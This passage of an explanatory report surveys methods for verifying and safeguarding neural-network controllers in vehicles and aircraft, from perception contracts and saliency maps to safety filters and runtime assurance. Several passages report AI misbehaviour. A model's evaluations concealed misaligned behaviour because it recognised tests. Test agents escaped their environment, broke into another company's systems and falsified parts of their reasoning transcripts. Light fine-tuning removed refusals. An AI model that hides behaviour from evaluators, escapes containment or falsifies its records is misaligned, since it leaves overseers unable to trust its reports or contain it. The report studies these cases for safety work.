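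Some results depend heavily on T, because the tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of T. The peak of 1.01 in fog would fall within the limit if T were 1.83 seconds. At 1.5 seconds, which the researchers cite as a typical human reaction time, the tolerance would be 52 percent larger and would also cover the sequences of 1.18 and 1.21. The tolerance is also inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 60 miles per hour, a more usual highway speed, the formula gives a ninth of the tolerance.

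A blended picture also only approximates light fog or dusk. At s = 0.41 the network receives something like a double exposure of a clear road and a foggy one. There is reason to doubt that looking similar is enough, because the researchers' abandoned fog formula produced convincing pictures, yet the network steered quite differently on them. For now, the method is therefore more useful for choosing which conditions to drive in next than for replacing test drives.

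Other researchers use a second neural network to supply the set of pictures. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) train a network to compress road images into a few numbers and rebuild them. They attach the rebuilding half to the driving network so that the verifier can search over those few numbers. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a generator that produces images of what the camera would see from a given position. They sample starting positions at random and check each one against every image the generator can produce. If all 1,000 of 1,000 sampled positions pass, their formula gives 95 percent confidence that at least 95.7 percent of all starting positions are safe for a stated number of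 steps. The proof assumes that the generator can produce an image within a fixed distance of any image the real camera could take, which no finite collection of photographs can establish.

### Three ways to reach the whole machine

A proof about a network's steering angles does not by itself show where the car will go. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the work into three proofs: that the network has some property, that this property remains meaningful after the software has resized and rescaled the camera image, and that, if it does, the whole machine is safe. For the last proof, engineers often treat the network as a box with known errors so that they don't have to look inside it. They can describe those errors in several ways, each resting on its own assumption.

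A perception contract is a limit on the network's error that is small enough for the rest of the machine to be provably safe. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, its network estimates this as x + e, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half that estimate. The new position is x − (x + e)/2, or (x − e)/2. If x and e are both between −0.6 and 0.6, so is the new position. So a car that starts within 0.6 metres of the centre stays within 0.6 metres, provided the network's error never exceeds 0.6 metres.

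This proof takes two lines and works for a network of any size. But its proviso covers every image the car will ever see, which brings back the specification gap. Watson and colleagues point out that a contract also doesn't measure safety once the network breaks it. A network fails whether it exceeds the limit in one image out of a million or in every second image.

A probabilistic model of perception avoids this by counting how often the network gives each answer for each true position, as in the TaxiNet calculation earlier. It assumes that these frequencies will stay the same in use, but TaxiNet's changed sharply in the dark. The usual model also treats the error at each step as independent of the last, although a wet patch that causes one miss may still be in view in the next image.

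In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a check on whether the model still applies. They give each error frequency a range instead of a single value and calculate the lowest probability of safe operation within those ranges. They then collect data in the new surroundings and estimate the probability that the true frequencies there fall inside the ranges. An engineer might learn that the machine has at least a 99 percent chance of operating safely if the model holds, but that the model has only a 40 percent chance of holding on a new road. The two figures together are much more informative than the first alone, but somebody has to gather data on the new road before the machine can rely on them.

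Conformal prediction uses a network's output to build a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Engineers set aside some labelled images and score the network's error on each, for instance as one minus the probability it gave to the right answer. With 825 images and a target of 99 percent, they take the 818th smallest score as a threshold. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than that threshold. If the new image and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the right answer at least 99 percent of the time. The method assumes nothing else about the network or the images.

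*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a simulated robot that stood in for a taxiing aircraft. The network sorted each image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading, and the robot could take an action only if it was safe for every combination in the prediction set.

Driving breaks the assumption of exchangeability. The set-aside images came from random positions on the taxiway, but in use the robot's steering determines what it sees next. Suppose 5 percent of those images came from near the edge, and the sets contained the truth for 80 percent of these and for all the rest. The sets would then contain the truth for 99 percent of images overall, but for only 80 percent of what a robot sees once it has drifted to the edge. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images while the protected robot drives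 and repeating the procedure, but they leave open whether this would restore the guarantee.

Small risks also accumulate. The researchers prove that if a robot with perfect perception always has a permitted action, and each such action carries a risk of at most λ, the probability of an accident within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, the bound reaches 96 percent after 30 steps. In their calculations for the robot with imperfect perception, the sets generally made a crash less likely. But higher confidence levels required larger sets, and the robot often got stuck because no action was safe for everything in them. At the highest confidence levels, it completed fewer runs than a robot without the sets.

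### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of this approach would apply it to AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposes requiring developers of high-risk systems to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would have three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model.

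The world model is needed because a network produces only a steering angle, and whether anyone gets hurt also depends on the car, the road and the people nearby. The paper ranks possible world models from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through models that human experts have audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. It ranks specifications in a similar way. One level allows a logical formula in which neural networks stand for concepts that are hard to define. "Never hit a pedestrian" could then be a formal specification, with a network deciding what counts as a pedestrian, but the proof would not cover a person whom that network failed to recognize.

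Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any such model will contain errors and want the guarantee to reflect them. In their simplest example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that holds for n steps in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second and a model that is wrong once in 1,000 steps, this bound falls to 55 percent after one minute.

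Nobody can model people exactly, so one proposal is to list a set of possible human behaviours and prove the system safe for all of them. For example, a car might have to be safe whichever way a pedestrian steps. This is sound if the set is wide enough, but a car that must allow for every pedestrian on a crowded pavement jumping into the road can hardly move.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that it would land. Dickson also doubts that anyone will obtain strong guarantees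 that drones will never harm people.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers these and other objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. A monitor can compare the model with reality during use and switch to a backup controller when they diverge. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, so it is better to write them down where others can check them.

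The last reply is sound, and it also applies to contracts and conformal prediction, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it true. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. Even if that is right about such systems, it gives little reassurance about a car, which can kill someone because its model of the world is poor.

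Ammann's reply also narrows the claim by describing the approach as best suited to fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It describes the approach as less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, as driving on a city street does.

The follow-up so far has mostly been Safeguarded AI, a research programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, has run since mid-2024 and plans to finish at the end of 2027. The original goal was to show AI working in safety-critical settings behind a "gatekeeper" that would let through only actions with a proof of safety. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that ARIA cancelled the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving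 so fast that they would probably soon acquire the needed skills anyway.

By May 2026 Ammann was running the programme. In its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that ARIA has moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are planned for cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall for connections to power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

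The method suits a firewall far better than a car, because a firewall's inputs are packets of data whose format engineers have already defined exactly. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to audit carefully. For a car with a camera, one of those assumptions is how often, and in what conditions, its network fails to detect a pedestrian.

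## Can explanations tell us whether a network will act safely?

Engineers can count how often a network misses pedestrians, but the count does not show why, so they can only guess where else the network will fail. An explanation could supply the cause, though how good the explanation has to be depends on who needs it.

An engineer debugging a detector needs an explanation that helps her find the fault. If it is wrong, she loses an afternoon, because she will test it before she changes anything. An assessor reviewing a safety case needs an explanation that also holds in untested situations. An operator needs to know within seconds whether to take over. An investigator has months after a death, but must establish what caused the machine's action, because a merely plausible account could blame the wrong person. Kapusta and colleagues treat explainability partly as a safety control, since users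 who understand a system can avoid some mishaps. They also warn that opacity makes failures harder to diagnose.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel of an image according to how much it affected the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the same quantity that an attacker uses to find harmful changes. If S is the score for "pedestrian", the map's value at pixel i is

E_i = ∂S/∂x_i

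A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can miss an input's contribution. For example, if a network computes S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from a pixel x, then S rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave the pixel blank, even though setting x to 0 would reduce S to 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black picture, and multiplies each input's average by its change from the baseline. Between 0 and 3 the average gradient is 1/3, so x is credited with 3 × 1/3 = 1, its full contribution. Another method, Guided Backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero as it works backward through the ReLU units.

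*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrawing the map at each stage. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map that explains the network should change. Plain gradient maps did change, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's late layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it with GradCAM, stayed the same whatever happened to the weights. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the positive and negative values were by then unrelated to the original ones.

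The researchers also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar pictures.

This matters for cases like the drone detector that relied on shadows. A faithful map would highlight the shadow but not the walker, and an engineer would see the problem at once. A map that traces edges would outline both, whether or not the detector relied on shadows, so she could conclude that the detector was responding to people.

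Later work has partly softened the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the test, but cites a 2023 finding that the similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some structure from the image survives the randomisation. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be useless for a practical task.

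A more direct check removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the score drops. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a benchmark that also retrained the networks after each removal. Several methods in that benchmark ranked pixels little better than chance. The paper also cites studies in which changes to a picture that were too small to see altered the map. But removal tests have a weakness, because a picture with pieces missing is unlike the pictures in the training set. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), one method drew tight regions around the signer's fingers and another drew loose patches over the whole hand. When the network was given only the tight regions, its confidence fell by 97.40 percent on average. The researchers concluded that the sharper map was less faithful because the network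 also used the surroundings. They may be right, but isolated fingers are also an unfamiliar input, which alone might explain the drop in confidence.

Heat maps are therefore most useful for debugging, where an engineer can test a suspicion by editing the image. They are of little use to an assessor, because each map covers only one image. They are also poor at warning an operator that the detector has missed a person, the error the operator most needs to know about, because there is no detection to attach a map to.

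### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use models they can follow directly. An explanation either matches the network in every case, and could replace it, or is wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. Rudin also disputed the common belief that opaque models are more accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of past offences, short rules are often just as accurate.

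Much of an autonomous machine fits that description. Once a drone's software has a list of people and their distances, a short rule can determine whether the drone may move. An assessor can read the rule, an operator can predict its effect, and an investigator can apply it again to the recorded data.

The usual objection to readable models is that none matches deep networks on raw camera images, because individual pixels have no meaning that a rule could use. Rudin and co-workers have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so users can see which examples led to the answer. But a deep network still calculates the resemblance, so users learn which patches the network treats as alike, but not why.

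Newer evidence suggests that readability and accuracy conflict less than people thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, an early image network. Researchers had found almost no neurons (single units) with an understandable role in its last layer. After design changes of a kind engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

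Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. A label on a neuron is also much less informative than a readable rule. An assessor who knows that a unit responds to pedestrians still doesn't know which pedestrians it fails to respond to. For now, engineers can follow Rudin's advice in planning and control, but the detector remains opaque.

### Reading a network's internal activity

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal values represent and how they produce its behaviour. Most of this research now concerns language models, which newer driving systems often contain. In 2023 researchers found combinations of neurons that seemed to stand for single concepts. But *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced conflicting maps of the same model, and that tools built on the maps generally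 did no better than simpler methods.

Two leading teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December. Anthropic's team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, so it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic runs monitors based on this method in production. Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

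Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how one such translator works. At a chosen layer, a language model's state is a long list of numbers, h. One copy of the model turns h into a short English description, z. A second copy, R, turns the description back into numbers, and training adjusts both copies to

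minimise the average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy cannot rebuild h accurately. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in h.

The formula rewards accurate reconstruction, and a false description can still help with that. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, so the researchers look for themes that recur. They also check descriptions by intervening in the model. When a model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse, converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model's state. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

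Even an unreliable description can help with debugging. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the engineers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. They could check the data directly, so they did not have to trust the descriptions.

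Internal tools can also help an assessor refute a claim of safety. When Anthropic tested its model Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, but Nanda and colleagues report that the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. A tool that captures only part of what happens inside a model can reveal a problem this way, but it cannot establish that no problem remains.

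Cammarata is more optimistic about full understanding, and estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron responses in one language model have a single main role. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, cautions that this figure is not directly comparable with an earlier one of 1.7 percent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. Engineers cannot yet use these language-model results to find out which pedestrians a camera network will miss.

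### Written reasoning and what drives the car

Some driving models write one or more sentences of reasoning before they choose a path, for instance that a pedestrian is entering the crossing and the car should slow down. This reasoning is useful as an explanation only if it reflects what determined the path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images the same, changed the model's written reasoning and measured how far the planned path moved. To account for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the average movement in metres. Its last column shows how often the path ended on the side, left or right, that the unedited reasoning had stated.

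| Model and driving data | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

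AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when the text was removed than when its meaning changed. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, but changing the meaning moved its path only 19.46 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is a severe comparison, however, and the rewritten decision still shifted the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.09 metres, more than half the width of a 3.5-metre lane, so its reasoning has some influence.

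The last column is hard to interpret. Alpamayo-1.5 matched its stated direction no more often than a coin toss would, but its statements include small moves, such as nudging right to pass a stopped truck. A car that nudges right on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left. AutoVLA's high score is also ambiguous because the model receives a driving instruction as input. An instruction to turn left could produce both the sentence and the turn without the sentence influencing the path.

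Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove an object that the model had labelled as relevant. The object consistently no longer appeared in the model's new reasoning, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always follow that reasoning.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in street scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered better did not tend to produce more accurate paths in the altered scenes, although with so few models the study could have detected only a strong relationship.

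Training that rewards agreement between a model's reasoning and its path can make the reasoning more faithful. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the path while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then rewarded a model when a second network judged that the scene, the reasoning and the path agreed. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 18 percent over training on path errors alone, and by 4 percent over the best existing method. The model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare events they had added to the images. They acknowledge that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could learn to write reasoning that fits its path while computing the path in some other way.

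*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, lists the link between reasoning and action as one of the field's central obstacles. In general-purpose models, written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

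Investigators have already had to rely on AI agents' written reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR could not query the main model again, and it found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

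If a car had stored its camera images and its maker had kept the exact software version, crash investigators could replay the images, erase the victim's umbrella as Manalu and colleagues erased objects, and see whether the network then detected her. This would directly test whether the umbrella caused the network to miss her, without relying on anything the network had written, but it would not explain how training had produced the weakness.

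### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An accurate explanation does not improve safety if the person reading it still accepts the network's wrong answer. People may do this because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it.

In a 2023 experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps counter this tendency. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays, sometimes with a prediction from an AI model. On their own, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Heat maps should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to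 be due to chance.

Readable models don't necessarily solve the problem either. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Those who could see how a model with few inputs worked were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

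These participants were not driving or flying anything, and an operator usually has less time. In the three seconds or so it takes to read a twelve-word sentence, a car at 30 miles per hour covers 40 metres, well over twice its braking distance. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) works through an invented air traffic system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. A controller who can't understand the recommendation in time may start to ignore the system, or accept its advice without understanding it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) notes that military operators have made both mistakes with earlier automation.

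A warning may be useful without explaining the network. Larwood and colleagues suggest alerting the operator when the system nears the edge of its operational design domain, though they admit that that point can be hard to detect. An alert that the camera is dirty or the light is too low is quick to read and makes clear what is wrong.

### If it works, does anyone need to know why?

Doctors prescribe some medicines without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they help. *The Beauty of Something Grown* makes a similar point about steam engines, which people used long before they understood them. Browne and Bailey accept that full explainability may be unattainable for complex networks, and want confidence to be based on extensive testing.

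This argument is strong when the conditions of use closely resemble those of the test. A passenger deciding whether to take a driverless taxi in Phoenix learns more from millions of miles of crash data than from any heat map. But drug trials are informative because future patients' bodies work much like those of the participants, and because the tablets stay the same. Developers retrain networks, and lighting and streets change. It would also take far too long to measure failure rates as low as aviation requires. Even in medicine, regulators continue to monitor a drug after approval, and knowledge of how it works helps doctors anticipate dangerous combinations that no trial included.

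A tablet also cannot recognise that it is in a trial, but Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about what a test requires respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. There is no reason to expect a small steering network to recognise tests, but a driving system that includes a large language model might.

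Explanations also complement trials because they can suggest which ones to run. For example, a heat map that highlights a walker's shadow gives an engineer a reason to test the drone under cloud, which more flights in sunshine would not have done. She can then measure how many people it misses in those conditions.

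## How can a safety limit be added after training?

Once an engineer knows how many people her drone misses under cloud, she can retrain its network to be more cautious, or leave the network unchanged and add a component between it and the motors that blocks dangerous commands. Retraining changes what the network tends to do, whereas a blocking component can limit what the drone does whatever the network outputs. To do this, the component needs accurate information about the drone and its surroundings.

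### Training with a penalty

In reinforcement learning, a network earns a reward r for actions that advance its task. To train safety in, engineers add a cost c for breaking a rule, such as 1 for every second the drone spends within ten metres of a person, and set a budget d for that cost. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give the standard form of the problem, which for a single rule is:

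maximise over π the average of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

subject to the average of Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, which is how the network chooses an action aₜ in each situation sₜ. The factor γ, just below 1, gives later steps slightly less weight. The averages are over all the flights that could result. A common method trains on r − λc, raising λ while the average cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below.

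The budget limits an average rather than each act. If d is 0.1 and γ is ignored, a drone that strays over the limit for one second on every tenth flight meets the budget, but so does one that hovers beside somebody's head for ten seconds on one flight in a hundred. Setting d to zero rules out both in theory, but training can only estimate the average from a finite number of flights. By the 3/n rule, even 3,000 flights without a breach are compatible with a breach on one flight in 1,000.

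### How later training can undo it

Retraining a network can erase safety behaviour that depends on its weights. Retraining changes those same weights to lower the loss on new examples, and that loss does not penalise forgetting the old safety rule unless the new examples also exercise it.

Robot models lose ordinary skills this way. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a model reached 93 percent success on new tasks after plain retraining, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8 to 16.6 percent. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that a model trained only on robot movements dropped from 88.87 to 0.04 percent on a test of yes-or-no questions about pictures. Guessing would score about half, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Adding one general picture question to the training for every robot example did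 not prevent the decline.

Further training can also remove a model's safety behaviour while leaving most of its skills intact. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took language models that refused almost every harmful request and trained them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, 85.7 percent of harmful requests then got an unsafe answer. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent in a comparison run. They propose that a model still recognises harmful requests after the new training, but that refusing depends on a narrow link in the last layers between that recognition and the output, which small changes to the weights there can break. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which fits this account. Restricting how far training moves the weights delayed the loss of refusals, but helped less as the amount of new data grew.

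A steering network doesn't refuse requests, so those percentages don't apply to it. Coursey and colleagues studied a closer case, a simulated robot arm doing a series of household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. When the task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, violations by an arm trained with a cost budget spiked, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They spiked again when the button task returned. The researchers trained another arm with a penalty for changing weights that had mattered in earlier tasks, and subtracted the safety cost from its reward. This arm avoided the spikes, and its total safety cost was about a third as large. But it completed only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent for the first arm, which may partly explain the lower safety cost, since an arm that does less has fewer chances to tip over the mug.

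Besides retesting a retrained network, developers can rule out some forgetting in advance. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this with the interval arithmetic used in network verification. It fixes the inputs and lets the weights vary, the reverse of usual verification. The inputs are a complete list of the situations in which some action is dangerous. SafeAdapt looks for an interval around each weight such that every network inside those intervals chooses a safe action in every listed situation. During later training, it moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the edge.

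One test of SafeAdapt used a grid of 16 squares representing a frozen lake with holes, then moved the holes and trained the network on the new layout. After plain retraining, only one network in ten still avoided the holes in the old layout, and none reached the goal square. With the standard penalty on changing important weights, six in ten avoided the holes and three reached the goal. With SafeAdapt, all ten avoided the holes and nine reached the goal, and all ten also learned the new layout. In a second game, which involved collecting apples, plain retraining led to no unsafe runs on the old layout, so retraining doesn't always cause forgetting. SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the old task and depends on a complete list of dangerous situations, which nobody can write for camera images.

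### Filters that correct each action

A safety filter leaves the weights alone and checks every action before the machine carries it out. Its designers choose a function h of the machine's state x that is at least zero wherever the machine is safe. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. Forbidding only those actions that would make h negative at the next instant is not enough, since a drone flying at full speed one metre from a wall is still undamaged but can no longer stop. A control barrier function is an h for which the machine can always satisfy a stricter condition:

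dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. The closer the machine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

A first example is a drone that responds instantly to speed commands, where h is its distance in metres from a line it must not cross. If it approaches the line at speed u, then dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α at 1 per second, the drone may approach at 8 metres per second when it is 8 metres away, at 2 when it is 2 metres away, and not at all when it is on the line. Even if it always approaches as fast as the filter allows, its distance after t seconds is h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks but never reaches zero.

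When the network proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that doesn't:

minimise over u ‖u − u_network‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose the drone is 8 metres from the line and the network commands 10 metres per second forward and 3 sideways. The filter reduces the forward speed to 8 and leaves the sideways speed at 3. If the network had commanded 5 forward, the filter would have changed nothing.

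Real drones have momentum, so h has to include the stopping distance. A drone flying at 10 m/s that starts to brake 0.5 seconds after the command, and then slows at 5 m/s², covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres before the brakes act and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while they do. It needs 15 metres in all. At a distance D from an obstacle and a speed v, a suitable function is

h = D − (0.5v + v²/10)

The v² term makes speed expensive. At 20 m/s the drone needs 50 metres.

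The value of α determines how early the filter acts. At a steady 10 m/s, h falls by 10 metres every second, so the condition fails when αh drops below 10. If α is 1, this happens 25 metres from the obstacle, and the filter begins to slow the drone gently. If α is 10, it happens at 16 metres, and the filter brakes hard.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

A filter of this kind corrects the network's commands a little at a time. Simplex, the older form of runtime assurance, replaces the network altogether when a limit is near. It has a monitor, a switching rule and a fallback. For the drone, the monitor would measure speed and distance ten times a second. The switching rule would test whether the drone could still stop in time if the network kept control until the next check. At 10 m/s the drone covers one metre between checks, so the fallback, a brake, has to take over at 16 metres instead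 of 15.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not need the abilities of the controller it replaces. For example, a brake that can only stop can guard a network that steers between trees. This makes the approach attractive to regulators, because engineers can build the monitor and the brake from conventional code and check them with conventional methods.

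Aviation already has a standard for adding a safety limit, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing during design that a complex function is safe. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the standard. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies an earlier version of it to learned components. According to the Collins slides, such a component may still contain surprises, and the surrounding monitors are meant to keep them from affecting the aircraft's safety.

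Military pilots have relied on the same principle for years. Flying a working aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, who can black out or lose their bearings in hard turns. An automatic system tracks the terrain and the flight path, and when it predicts a collision, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother version on a modified F-16 over five flights in September 2024. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so their fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The system predicts what would happen if that turn began now and takes h to be the smallest margin along the way. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

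u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_fallback, with λ = e^(−βh)

At the limit, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the fallback has full control. Further away, the pilot has most of the control. If h were a distance in metres and β were 0.1, the fallback would supply 37 percent of the command ten metres from the limit and 90 percent one metre from it.

A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 tests. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and inside its permitted airspace. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model assumed. Near the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the system, and the system stepped in earlier than it needed to. The team had previously used the method to stop a small drone from over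 100 km/h without crossing a boundary.

Singletary heads a company that develops such filters, but the flight data are detailed and include the overshoots. No neural network flew the aircraft in these tests, but that matters little here because the mathematics does not depend on who or what gives the commands, and a pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding substitute. A more important difference from a drone flying among pedestrians is that an aircraft's instruments measure its height and position directly.

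### VLSA: a filter for robots that follow instructions

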